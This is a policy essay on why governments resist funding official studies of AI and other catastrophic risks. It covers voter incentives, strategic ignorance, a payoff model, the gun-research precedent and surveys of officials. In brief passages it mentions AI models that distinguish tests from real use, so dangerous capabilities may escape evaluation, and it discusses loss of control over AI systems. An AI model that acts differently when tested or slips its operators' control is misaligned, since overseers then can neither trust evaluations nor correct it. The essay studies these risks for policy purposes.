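# Why governments resist funding studies of AI risk, and what persuades them

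## What an official study of AI risk is and how one gets funded

An official study of AI risk is one that a government or legislature orders, pays for or carries out itself. It assesses what advanced artificial intelligence might do to public safety or the economy. Officials often speak well of such work. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called it "an essential tool for policymakers and world leaders". In 2022, the US Congress passed a law ordering an assessment of threats to human civilization, including emerging technologies.

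Yet governments have ordered few studies of the worst AI might do, and have funded and published fewer. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) write in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, that AI is still "a peripheral concern to decision-makers". The Cambridge risk researchers Recchia and Belfield asked whether governments have well-funded, practiced plans for the gravest risks they face, and answered with "an emphatic no". Part of the reason is that a study has to pass through several people's hands before anyone can act on it, and it can be stopped at any step.

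### The basic terms

Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills very many people or breaks a society's basic functions, such as its power supply or its government. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* reserves "global catastrophic risk" for events that would seriously harm or set back civilization worldwide, and "existential risk" for human extinction. It also defines a "catastrophic incident", which can be much smaller, as a disaster that causes extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption in one area. A study of the worst hurricane season imaginable and a study of human extinction would both fall under the same part of the code, so whoever orders a study has to specify which kind of risk they mean.

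Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of them. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new term covers all AI, including chatbots and spam filters. Existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?* A bill that orders a study of "superintelligence" therefore needs to specify that it means the hypothetical kind.

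Loss of control is the most troublesome of these terms. It generally means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it in similar terms. Bengio and colleagues, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), define it more narrowly, as a situation in which nobody controls the system and getting control back is "either extremely costly or impossible". A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date", and on a loose reading it technically covers a chatbot that gets around one of its own guardrails. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common definition that people could readily act on, although California law and the EU's code already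 use the phrase. This is a practical problem for anyone drafting a study, because under the loose reading an agency could write a whole report about misbehaving chatbots without covering the case that worried the legislator.

### Why floods are easier

Hydrologists start from a river's past water levels to assess its flood risk. If the water has reached a certain height about once a century, the chance of a flood that high in any one year is about 1 percent, and the chance of at least one in 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or roughly 26 percent. Past repair bills show what the damage costs. Multiplying the probability of a flood by its cost gives a finance ministry an expected loss to compare with the price of a flood wall.

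The method can be applied even to very rare disasters. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) is the study that Congress ordered in 2022, carried out at the research organization RAND. It uses the geologic record to estimate the annual chance of a supervolcanic eruption at 6.7 × 10⁻⁵, or about one eruption every 15,000 years. An asteroid large enough to devastate a country strikes about every 100,000 years.

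For AI they had nothing comparable. They called the risk "entirely novel" and found little empirical evidence or rigorous modeling of its likelihood or consequences. They thought the usual fallback, a structured procedure for asking experts for probabilities, would probably fall short for a risk this new. The likelihood also depends on what people decide about the safety and use of AI systems, and AI developers and regulators, unlike a river, might change what they do in response to a published forecast.

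So the RAND team assessed processes instead of probabilities. It examined how a catastrophe could unfold, what its effects would be, where someone could interrupt it, and which links in the chain are poorly understood. That is a sensible way to study a danger with no past cases, but it gives a budget official no number to compare with the one for the flood wall. Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem an "evidence dilemma": governments may lock in measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

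### The forms a study can take

The cheapest form of official study is an entry in a risk register, a government's list of the emergencies it prepares for, with estimates of their likelihood and impact. The UK publishes one, the National Risk Register. An entry lists AI alongside pandemics and floods and obliges somebody to rank it. The register draws on existing findings, so an entry adds no new ones, and the scoring relies on numbers that are not available for AI.

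A commissioned report goes deeper, with specialists gathering the existing research, assessing its quality and identifying where experts disagree. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, and nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations advised on it. Such a report can establish the state of knowledge on a given date, but it does not necessarily recommend what a government should do. The 2026 report deliberately makes no specific policy recommendations.

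Temporary commissions mainly make recommendations. Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2019, the annual defense policy law, and told it to review advances in AI and report to Congress and the president. Commissioners can hear witnesses and decide what a government should change, but the commission then disbands, and others have to push for action on its findings. Some departments keep a panel of their own officials, such as the Pentagon's AI steering committee.

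A standing testing body produces new evidence by experimenting on AI models directly. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), can test, for example, whether a particular model can break into a computer network. The findings go out of date as new models appear. They have also become harder to trust because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected.

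Economic questions call for a statistical survey, in which a government asks firms or workers the same questions at regular intervals, as in federal workplace surveys. A well-run survey shows whether jobs, wages or the use of AI are changing, and in which trades, but only once the change has begun.

The last category is contingency plans and exercises. A contingency plan sets out in advance who does what if a named emergency happens, and officials rehearse it in an exercise. Neither shows how likely the emergency is, but an exercise does expose gaps that would matter in a real emergency, such as two agencies that each think the other is in charge, or a power to shut something down that no one holds.

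### Assessing a risk and planning for it

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, the 2022 law behind the RAND study, separates assessing risks from planning for them. People in government often treat the two as one job and make the plan wait for the assessment. Title 6 of the U.S. Code requires a report on likelihood and consequences over the next 30 years, which must also describe the uncertainties and explain what limits the government's ability to judge the risks. It also requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to add an annex to federal operational plans on how to keep the population fed, sheltered and safe after a catastrophe. The planners must assume that several kinds of critical infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments barely function, and that the military cannot help much. The Federal Emergency Management Agency then has a year to lead an exercise,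 and a report on the exercise is due to Congress within a year after that.

None of those assumptions depends on what caused the disaster. Yet in the RAND study, Willis and colleagues list ways to improve response and recovery for every threat they examined except AI. They suggest stockpiling food and medical supplies for nuclear war, but write that the category is "not applicable" for AI, given the uncertainty about pathways and outcomes. They also recommend developing plans once assessments are backed by adequate evidence, though they add that planners should adapt to uncertainties that no research will resolve.

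"Not applicable" seems too strong, because a town without electricity for a month needs water and medicine whether a storm, a war or an AI system brought the grid down. Uncertainty is a bigger problem for the parts of a plan that are specific to AI, such as who may order a data center offline and on what evidence, but work has started on those too. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* bases its framework on whether regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and in the costly cases responders can still act. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give AI safety institutes formal crisis-response mandates, with funding and trigger conditions set in advance.

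### Five stages, and how a study fails at each

Suppose a US senator wants to know whether electric utilities could keep the power on if an AI system managing their networks stopped obeying its operators. A study of that question has to pass through five stages. It must be ordered, funded, carried out, published and used.

The senator can order a study by writing the requirement into a bill. Most such provisions specify what the report must contain, who must submit it, who receives it, the deadline, and whether it recurs, according to *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020) by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. The Research Service found more than 3,000 reporting requirements in the laws of the 2017–2018 Congress alone. The best bill to use is probably the National Defense Authorization Act, because it passes nearly every year and includes many unrelated provisions.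 Even so, a bill can fail, or pass without defining "loss of control". A letter to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, is quicker to write, but GAO has limited resources and starts first on work that a statute requires or that senior leaders and committee heads request, so a junior member may wait a long time.

In the United States, an authorization is a law that orders or permits an activity, and an appropriation is a separate law that provides the money. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno 2023) explains that an authorization by itself funds nothing. Congress can order the grid study and then appropriate less than the study costs, or nothing, even if the first law authorized "not less than" a given sum. An agency with no appropriation it can use for the study may not spend money meant for other purposes on it, but is still legally required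 to do the study. If a general operating account covers the work, the agency can go ahead, but the study then competes for staff time with everything else the agency does.

The route in Britain is shorter because Parliament votes each department's spending in broad totals, and a minister can commission a study from the department's own budget without a new law. The UK government commissioned the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes, and housed its secretariat in UK AISI. Fewer people can block a study this way, but a later minister can quietly stop it, and it may have no deadline unless Parliament has legislated.

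Once funded, the agency needs people who understand the subject, but technical expertise on extreme risks tends to be outside government, according to Recchia and Belfield. It also needs data, most of which is held by private companies, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. If a utility or an AI developer declines to share its failure records, the grid study can go ahead and still have too little data to be useful. Studies also run late. The 2022 law gave the Department of Homeland Security one year, until December 2023, to send Congress its report on catastrophic risk. The department publicly released the RAND assessment around the end of October 2024, about ten months after that deadline (Pielke 2024, *Global Existential Risks*).

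**Publication.** Until recently, a finished report could sit in a committee's files. Since 2023, agencies have had to deposit many of the reports that Congress requires with the Government Publishing Office 30 to 60 days after submitting them, under rules set out in GPO's *Congressionally Mandated Reports*. GovInfo's *About Congressionally Mandated Reports* notes that not every mandated report has to appear. *Evaluating CMRA Compliance* (2026) compared the official list of 3,297 mandates with the 1,057 reports in the public repository and could match only 266 mandates, about 8 percent, to at least one deposit. The true compliance rate is surely higher, because the matching was imperfect and the publication rule does not cover every mandate on the list. Still, under every reading of the rule that the analysis tried, most mandates that plausibly required a deposit had none. Officials might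 also classify the useful parts of the grid study, since a list of ways to black out a region would interest attackers too.

A published study changes nothing until somebody with authority reads it and has a reason to respond. Congress has long kept poor track of the reports it requires. GAO's *A Systematic Management Approach Is Needed for Congressional Reporting Requirements* (1981) found that nobody followed up on late reports or monitored what happened to those that arrived. Almost four decades later, the Congressional Research Service still knew of no complete inventory of the reports agencies owed. Legislators can put pressure on an agency by making funding depend on a report. In a 2017 spending law, Congress barred the State Department from committing certain funds for Central America until it had submitted a plan for spending them. The senator could hold back part of an agency's budget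 for AI in the power grid until Congress receives the study and a reply from the officials who would have to act on it.

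## Theories of why governments avoid studying rare disasters

Many legislators and ministers who could order a study of a rare disaster never do. Researchers have offered four main explanations. Voters may reward politicians for relief after a disaster and overlook preparation before it. Voters may also be unable to tell whether preparation worked, or may distrust the politicians who want to pay for it. Most of the benefit may go to other countries and later governments, while the danger feels unreal. Finally, an alarming finding may oblige the official who requested the study to do something expensive. Most of the evidence comes from floods, storms and earthquakes, and concerns preparedness spending in general, of which studies are a small part.

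### Voters who reward relief

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with votes in American counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief was mostly money paid out after a disaster, for example to farmers who had lost crops. Preparedness covered flood control, firefighter training and, among much else, grants for studying likely losses from earthquakes and hurricanes. In simplified form, they estimated:

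Incumbent party's vote share = β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × previous vote share + county effect + year effect

The county effect removes lasting differences between counties, and the year effect removes anything that affected the whole country in that election. The spending variable is the logarithm of one plus the dollars spent per person in the three years before the vote.

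They estimated β₂, the reward for relief, at 0.454, so raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or 0.77 percentage points. They calculated that a 1 percent rise in relief nationwide would cost about $122 million and win about 4,500 votes, or roughly $27,000 per extra vote. The estimate for preparedness was −0.136, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Its standard error implies a 95 percent range from about −0.34 to +0.07, and even at the top of that range, voters rewarded preparedness less than a sixth as strongly as relief.

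Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented an average of more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 over the long run. An additional dollar would probably prevent less, since governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

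They also looked for the reason. Confusion about which president deserved the credit was probably not the cause, because voters gave no more credit for projects that began and ended within one presidential term. Larger projects did no better than small ones. The recipient of the money did matter, as relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris won none. This is discouraging for anyone proposing a study, because a study can't be paid out to households.

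If this explanation is right, governments will underfund studies of rare disasters however useful they are, and will fund more of them just after a highly visible disaster. California's levees fit this pattern. Experts were calling the state's flood defenses a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but voters approved a $4.1 billion flood-control bond only in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. Interest faded even in New Orleans. In late 2006, 30 percent of residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding, but by mid-2008 only 2 percent of voters named flood protection as their top concern. Ordinary disasters did not have even a temporary effect, since counties that suffered more damage received more relief but no measurable increase in preparedness money. *Focusing Attention, Defocusing Policy* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) offers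 one explanation for why bursts of attention do not become policy, using a model of voters who read too much into a recent climate disaster.

Later researchers have disputed the picture of the myopic voter. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2018) shows that a perfectly rational voter may vote differently after a disaster, because the disaster reveals something about how well the incumbent governs. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) challenges the picture more directly. In its 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 percent would put prevention ahead of relief, while 20 percent preferred relief. A hypothetical governor who had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for prevention gained 3.3 times as much support from the decision as one who had done the same for relief. In a follow-up survey in 2023,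 after the Covid-19 pandemic had faded from attention, respondents still strongly preferred prevention.

Survey answers don't commit people to anything, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 referendums since 1990 that state legislatures had put on general-election ballots and that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Voters passed 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of all referendums that legislatures put on general-election ballots. Eleven is a small sample, and legislatures may have held these votes when they expected to win, but the results do not suggest that voters oppose prevention.

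Both sets of findings can be true. Gilens and colleagues told their respondents directly whether the governor had increased spending on prevention or relief. Real voters see relief on the news but may never hear about a flood-control grant, so they cannot reward it. Politicians seem to misread voters' silence about prevention. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short, one of the three, tells officials who expect voters to punish prevention spending that "you are wrong", provided that the project is bipartisan and not wasteful and that officials explain why it is needed.

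Publicity may help preparedness spending win votes. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million under Project Impact, a preparedness program that involved local businesses and community leaders. Healy and Malhotra found that the Democrats, who then held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better between 1996 and 2000 in counties that received grants than elsewhere. They call the result only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways.

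### Prevention that voters cannot judge

When a disaster is prevented, the public sees nothing happen. Fox and Van Weelden (2015), in *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst*, model how this affects a policymaker who wants to keep the job. The policymaker can work on preventing a crisis or on things that matter when no crisis comes. The public sees only how things turn out, not the policymaker's ability or choice. If the crisis has a 1 percent chance of happening in a given term, then in 99 terms out of 100 the public will judge the policymaker on schools, roads and prices, and time spent on the crisis makes those results worse. The model predicts that policymakers prepare less for rarer crises, and neglect a rare enough crisis even if it would be catastrophic and the public would want it prevented. It also implies that letting voters see the preparation, not just its results, should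 help.

Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, offer a more pessimistic account, in which being able to see prevention spending makes the problem worse. In their model, voters can see how much an incumbent spends on prevention but not why. Politicians know more than voters about how likely the disaster is, and some can profit from the work, for example by steering contracts to friends. A corrupt politician will build a levee whether or not the town needs it, so a big levee budget is evidence of corruption. Fully rational voters therefore punish incumbents who spend more on prevention, even though they are certain that incumbents spend too little. Honest politicians limit their spending, and voters reelect them at very high rates.

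Experiments give this idea some support. In a laboratory study described in UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?*, groups of students used real money to try to prevent simulated disasters. Leaders knew what prevention cost and could exaggerate the figure to the citizens who paid for it. People were less willing to pay when the leaders seemed to benefit. But outside the laboratory, such suspicion does not seem to fully explain why people undervalue prevention. *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann 2023) asked people in flood-prone southern Malawi to choose between hypothetical parliamentary candidates. Respondents rewarded relief efforts more than preparedness efforts, but valued successful preparedness about as much as successful relief. They doubted that preparedness would work, and Hartmann found no evidence that corruption was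 the reason. Those who repeatedly saw preparedness succeed during the experiment became more willing to reward it.

These models explain reluctance to build levees better than reluctance to fund studies. A small research contract offers little to steal, so voters have less reason to suspect the politician who signs it. In Gailmard and Patty's model, an independent study could even help an honest politician by showing voters that the danger is real and that the levee is not a gift to a contractor. Honest incumbents should therefore want to order such studies. Few do, which suggests that something else also deters them.

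### Benefits that go elsewhere and dangers that feel unreal

Richard Posner, a US appeals court judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, examined why rare disasters are neglected in *Catastrophe* (2004). He focused on asteroid impacts, abrupt climate change, bioterrorism and a hypothetical particle accelerator accident that might convert the Earth into a small ball of "strange matter". According to *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) often exasperated review of the book, Posner also considered superintelligent machines but set them aside as decades of scientific progress away. His reasons for the neglect are cultural, psychological and economic, and include the absence of any central authority over the world's states, as Nathan and Hyams (2021) note in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*.

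The economic explanation is that a government that funds a study alone pays the full cost, but its country gets only part of the benefit, and much of that may come after the government leaves office. Suppose a study costs $20 million and would save the world $200 million in expected losses. A small country that would suffer 4 percent of those losses gains $8 million from the study, so it declines to pay for it. A larger country that would suffer 25 percent gains $50 million and pays. But if the savings arrive evenly over 30 years and the larger country's government cares only about the three years it expects to remain in office, it counts only $5 million of that gain and declines too. If this explanation is right, large countries should fund more of these studies than small ones, and countries that split the bill should fund more than those that act alone.

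When many countries contribute to a danger, they may also ignore expert advice about it. *Cassandra's Curse* (Colo, 2022) models an expert who advises many parties on how bad a harm they jointly cause will be. The expert cares about everyone's welfare, while each party cares about its own, so each has reason to suspect that the expert is exaggerating. When there are enough parties, or when the damage is mild, the advice conveys no information and everyone acts on their existing beliefs. A government that expects its study to be ignored in this way has little reason to fund it.

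Posner's psychological explanation starts with people's tendency to put off costly precautions when they do not know when a disaster will come. He told Maclean's, in *Getting around to disaster prevention*, that they procrastinate even more when repairs afterwards seem feasible, when the people in charge have short time horizons, and when nobody can attach an objective probability to the risk. RAND's researchers ran into this last problem with AI.

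Reviewing Posner's book in *Book Reviews* (Wiener 2005), Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, called this problem the "tragedy of the uncommons", in which a sudden, rare and annihilating event arrives without warning. He was contrasting it with the "tragedy of the commons", in which fishermen each take too much and exhaust a shared fishery. Societies often solve that problem because catches shrink and prices rise in time for people to agree on limits. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener 2016) argues that people misperceive and mismanage rare catastrophic risks for both psychological and political reasons. The public usually worries more than experts do about dangers that people have lived through, but Wiener argues that experts worry more than the public about these rare catastrophes.

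Rarity alone does not explain this neglect. Wiener's 2005 review cites research showing that people sometimes exaggerate rare dangers if they dread them enough. The United States spent heavily on airport security after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Healy and Malhotra suspect that it spent too much. The neglect seems to depend on whether people can picture the event, which is easier after a recent case. If so, governments would study rare dangers with a vivid precedent but neglect the rest.

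Some neglect is also reasonable. Wiener notes that governments cannot study every imaginable catastrophe, because the number grows without limit as they consider less probable ones. A precaution against one catastrophe can also raise the risk of another, as when an attempt to deflect an asteroid breaks it into several. Posner accepted that analyzing extremely unlikely events might not be worth the cost, but he thought the major risks justified serious spending. Even valuing a human life at only $50,000, when US regulators were using about $7 million, he put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. Parson found Posner's general method thin and unevenly applied, but was persuaded that each of the four risks Posner examined deserved more attention than it was getting.

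### Findings that oblige someone to act

So far the study has been something that officials undervalue. The British anthropologist Steve Rayner thought that institutions sometimes actively need not to know. In *Uncomfortable Knowledge* (2012), he argues that every organization runs on a simplified picture of the world, and that information which contradicts the picture threatens its ability to function. He describes four strategies for keeping such information out. Suppose that engineers tell a city its levees would fail in a strong hurricane:

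- **Denial.** The city refuses to acknowledge the warning or engage with it.
- **Dismissal.** The city acknowledges the warning but rejects it as mistaken or irrelevant, perhaps because the engineers used old maps.
- **Diversion.** The city starts some other activity that draws attention away, such as a campaign to get households to buy emergency kits.
- **Displacement.** The city works on a representation of the problem instead of the problem, for example by refining its computer model of flooding year after year while the levees stay as they are.

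Displacement is awkward for people who campaign for studies, because a government can use a study to avoid the issue. A minister who commissions a third review of a danger may be trying to understand it, or to delay action for another two years.

The sociologist Linsey McGoey emphasizes that ignorance can benefit the people who have it. In *The Logic of Strategic Ignorance* (2012), she examined how the US Food and Drug Administration licensed Ketek, an antibiotic that doctors later linked to liver failure. Regulators, physicians and the manufacturer competed to claim that they had known the least. After a disaster, people can defend themselves by showing that they did not know about the danger, but they lose that defense if an official study had already described it.

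This explanation predicts that officials will avoid the studies most likely to find problems, order those they expect to be reassuring, and prefer reports that stay confidential. The other three explanations imply that governments spend too little on studies, but not that officials fear particular answers.

### An illustrative model of the decision

A simple model illustrates how these incentives combine. Its numbers are invented and are in units of political advantage.

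An official gains credit R for ordering a study and pays a cost c in money and effort. With probability q, the study reports serious danger. The official must then either act, at cost A, or be seen to ignore the report, at cost K, and will choose whichever is cheaper. Without a study the official gains and loses nothing. The expected payoff from ordering one is therefore:

R − c − q × min(A, K)

Let R = 3, c = 1, q = 0.4, A = 10 and K = 6. Ignoring bad news does the official less harm than acting on it (K < A), so the payoff is 3 − 1 − 0.4 × 6 = −0.4, and the official orders no study. The table shows what happens when one or two of these numbers change.

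| Change | Payoff | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.4 | No study |
| Bad news is less likely (q = 0.2) | +0.8 | Study ordered, bad news ignored |
| Someone else pays for the study (c = 0) | +0.6 | Study ordered, bad news ignored |
| Acting is slightly cheaper (A = 7) | −0.4 | No study |
| Acting is much cheaper (A = 4) | +0.4 | Study ordered, bad news acted on |
| Ignoring is cheaper, as with a secret report (K = 3) | +0.8 | Study ordered, bad news ignored |
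| Ignoring is costlier, as with forced publication (K = 12) | −2.0 | No study |
| Ignoring is costlier and acting much cheaper (K = 12, A = 4) | +0.4 | Study ordered, bad news acted on |

Several changes that campaigners usually ask for backfire or achieve little. Paying for the study, or promising the official more credit, produces a report that the official then ignores. A rule that forces publication makes reports harder to ignore, so a nervous official becomes less willing to order one. Making it slightly easier to act changes nothing if ignoring the report is still easier. The change that gets a study both ordered and used is making it much easier to act, for example by preparing a contingency plan before the study is finished or setting aside money for the response in advance.

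An official who has no study may also face a penalty, N, from a statute, a committee or an angry public. The official then orders a study whenever its payoff is better than −N. A penalty of 1 is enough in the base case, but it has to exceed 2 when publication is forced. A publication rule therefore works best alongside a mandate, because officials can otherwise easily avoid the rule by not commissioning a study.

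The model leaves out the value of information, which is how much a study is expected to improve a later decision. Most of that value goes to the public, and the official benefits only to the extent that R includes it.

### Gun research as a precedent

The best-known American case of a legislature discouraging inconvenient research concerns guns. In 1993 a study led by the physician Arthur Kellermann and funded by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported that people who kept a gun at home were more likely to die by homicide there. The National Rifle Association and its allies in Congress accused the agency of campaigning for gun control. In 1996 Congress adopted the Dickey Amendment, which barred the CDC from using its injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". Congress also redirected $2.6 million, the amount the agency had been spending on gun research,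 to the study of brain injuries.

The amendment did not ban research, but the CDC largely withdrew from the field because officials could not tell which findings Congress would treat as advocacy, and the agency might lose its budget if they guessed wrong. In the model's terms, Congress had increased the penalty for bad news.

The case is useful because the other explanations fit it badly. Guns were killing over 25,000 Americans a year when Christoffel (2005) reviewed a book on the subject in the same *Book Reviews* column. The deaths were frequent, visible, domestic and easy to imagine. The research was unwelcome because of the policy its findings might support.

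This case is still imperfect evidence for Rayner's and McGoey's theories. CDC staff wanted to do the research, but legislators stopped them. The legislators said the research was biased. Objecting to bias is different from not wanting to know, although the two are hard to tell apart from outside. Much of the pressure on the legislators also came from an organized lobby, and most rare disasters have no lobby.

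It took two decades and a series of mass shootings for the restriction to ease. By 2012 Dickey had changed his mind and was calling for research, in a joint article with Mark Rosenberg, who had run the CDC's injury center during the dispute. President Obama directed the agency to resume work in 2013, after the school shooting at Sandy Hook, but Congress provided no dedicated money. In 2018, after another school shooting, in Parkland, Florida, language accompanying a spending law clarified that the CDC could study the causes of gun violence. In December 2019 Congress appropriated $25 million, split between the CDC and the National Institutes of Health. The ban on advocacy stayed in place, so legislators who opposed gun control could vote for research without appearing to vote for gun control. In the model, this makes the consequences of a study less harmful to them.

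### The studies that governments do fund

Any theory of why governments avoid studying rare disasters must also account for the studies they do fund. NASA tracks asteroids that could hit the Earth. Parson reports that by 2006 astronomers had catalogued 159 of the perhaps 200 to 250 that were at least a kilometer wide and passed close enough to be dangerous. Groups at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York and at CERN, the European physics laboratory, assessed the risk of a strange-matter catastrophe around the time that Brookhaven started a new collider in 2000. Federal grants have paid for studies of earthquake and hurricane losses, and Congress ordered the RAND assessment.

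Voter indifference does not prevent any of these. Healy and Malhotra found that voters neither reward preparedness nor clearly punish it, so an official with some other motive, such as scientific curiosity or pressure from a persistent committee chair, can still go ahead. Voter indifference therefore explains why the budgets are small, but not why some dangers get studied and others don't.

U.S. funding for asteroid surveys is hard to reconcile with the theory of spillovers and unreality. The whole world benefits from the catalog of asteroids, most of the benefit lies in the distant future, and an impact big enough to kill most people comes only once every 50 to 100 million years. But the country's own share of the benefit may justify the modest cost. The danger also has a precedent of sorts, since scientists can count the craters from past impacts, and an asteroid about 50 meters wide exploded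 over Siberia in 1908 and flattened a large area of forest. The survey also avoids the problem that Fox and Van Weelden describe, because a growing list of asteroids is a visible result even if none ever hits.

The fear of having to act best explains which studies go ahead. Asteroid surveys fit this theory because almost every asteroid that astronomers find will miss Earth, and nobody is to blame for one that hits. The collider assessments fit even better. Public controversy had made it hard for the physicists to refuse, and they had strong theoretical reasons to expect good news. Both results were reassuring. CERN's team put the upper limit on the risk at 1 in 500 million per year, and Brookhaven's main estimate was 1 in 500,000. Physicists' own institutions were also assessing machines that physicists wanted to run, so the choice of who did the study may have mattered as much as the decision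 to do one.

The RAND study fits this explanation less well, since Congress asked for it without any assurance of good news. But the members who ordered it could take the credit without having to deal with the result. The Department of Homeland Security had to produce the report and prepare the plans, and the report came out late.

No one has tested this fourth explanation with data comparable to Healy and Malhotra's. It rests on case studies and on a pattern that fits a handful of examples after the fact. If it is roughly right, though, an official who expects alarming findings about loss of control, and who thinks that acting on them would mean restricting a large and popular industry, has reason to avoid studying AI risk even if the study is cheap and voters would welcome it.

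## What officials and voters say in interviews and surveys

Interviews and surveys are the most direct evidence of how people in government think about extreme risks, although an official who avoids a study for fear of having to act on it is unlikely to admit this to a researcher. They also help show whether officials know too little about the danger or know enough and have no reason to act. Better information should lead to more studies in the first case but will change little in the second.

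### Sixteen interviews before and during the pandemic

From late 2019 through 2020, Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy, none of them elected politicians. Some were civil servants for the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission. The others worked for companies and civil society groups. The interviews lasted 30 to 80 minutes and covered the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well governments were handling them, and what obstacles they faced. Nathan and Hyams grouped the answers into four themes, which they called skepticism, realism, influence, and governance outside government.

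Interviewees were skeptical that existing arrangements would work in a crisis. One who had written AI policy was not sure what the response to a big international crisis involving AI would be. Several thought that governments prepare only after a disaster. In late 2019 a senior government adviser recalled that the United States had rethought homeland security only after September 11, 2001, and feared the same for pandemics: "Something's going to happen, and then it's going to be obvious". Covid-19 spread around the world within months, and although this adviser had understood the danger well, governments were not ready.

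One interviewee, an epidemiologist who had advised governments, said that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding, partly because governments treat emergencies as unpredictable, unusual events. An intergovernmental civil servant said that staff at the World Bank and the World Health Organization respond to instructions from member states, the day's news and competition from rival agencies. Both accounts fit the electoral theories of neglect, in which nobody gains from preparing. But an interviewee who had left a government research job for civil society blamed a lack of time, comparing lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs". From outside, it is hard to tell whether a legislator lacks the time to consider a risk or a reason to care about it.

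The interviewees were more hopeful about influence, meaning what one person can achieve by working well and choosing words carefully. One described a health ministry asking a treasury for "preparedness" money. The treasury will ask what the word means and what return to expect, but budget officials have no standard definition. Anyone asking for money to study loss of control over AI would face the same problem.

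The interviewees disagreed about the language of catastrophe. One said that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders and seems "too far out", and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" as closer to what policymakers already do. Another hoped that in three to five years it would be possible to mention existential risk to a four-star general without "be[ing] looked at like I'm a doomsday prepper". Nathan and Hyams suspect that familiar policy terms work better inside government, while the language of catastrophe may help raise public awareness, but it would take an experiment to show whether they are right.

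An interviewee who worked to influence legislators persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress that certain catastrophic risks deserved more attention. The two of them changed a small piece of language in a directive, and a significant amount of money went to ethics research on the subject. According to the interviewee, the member did not really care about these issues or understand them. This is one anonymous anecdote from someone who claims part of the credit, but it suggests that an aide can sometimes get research funded even when the legislator isn't interested.

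Several interviewees placed their hopes for governance outside government, in scientists, standards, research funders and investors. Interviewees did not bring up new official bodies, such as commissions for future generations, unprompted. This is discouraging for anyone who wants governments to do this work, because the interviewees knew government well.

Nathan and Hyams concluded that there were two kinds of failure. In the first, risks drop off the agenda almost by accident, because no one is responsible for them and officials are overstretched. Better procedures could fix that. The second kind comes from elections, economic competition and military rivalry, and better procedures and wording are unlikely to overcome it. They compared it to climate change, where senior officials have long accepted the science but still not acted decisively.

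Nathan and Hyams drew their small sample from trusted contacts and people those contacts introduced, and they do not claim it represents policymakers in general. Their findings reflect the views that some well-placed people held roughly two years before ChatGPT was released.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

In a much larger survey, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues put the same questions to 524 elected officials of American counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022, and to a separate sample of 504 in May and June 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. They asked what effects officials expected from AI between 2025 and 2050, whether government should regulate it, which federal policies would help, and whether the officials felt ready to make decisions about it.

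| Share of local officials who | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Thought government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| – among Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| – among Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be positive | 37% | 22% |
| Expected it to be negative | 35% | 55% |

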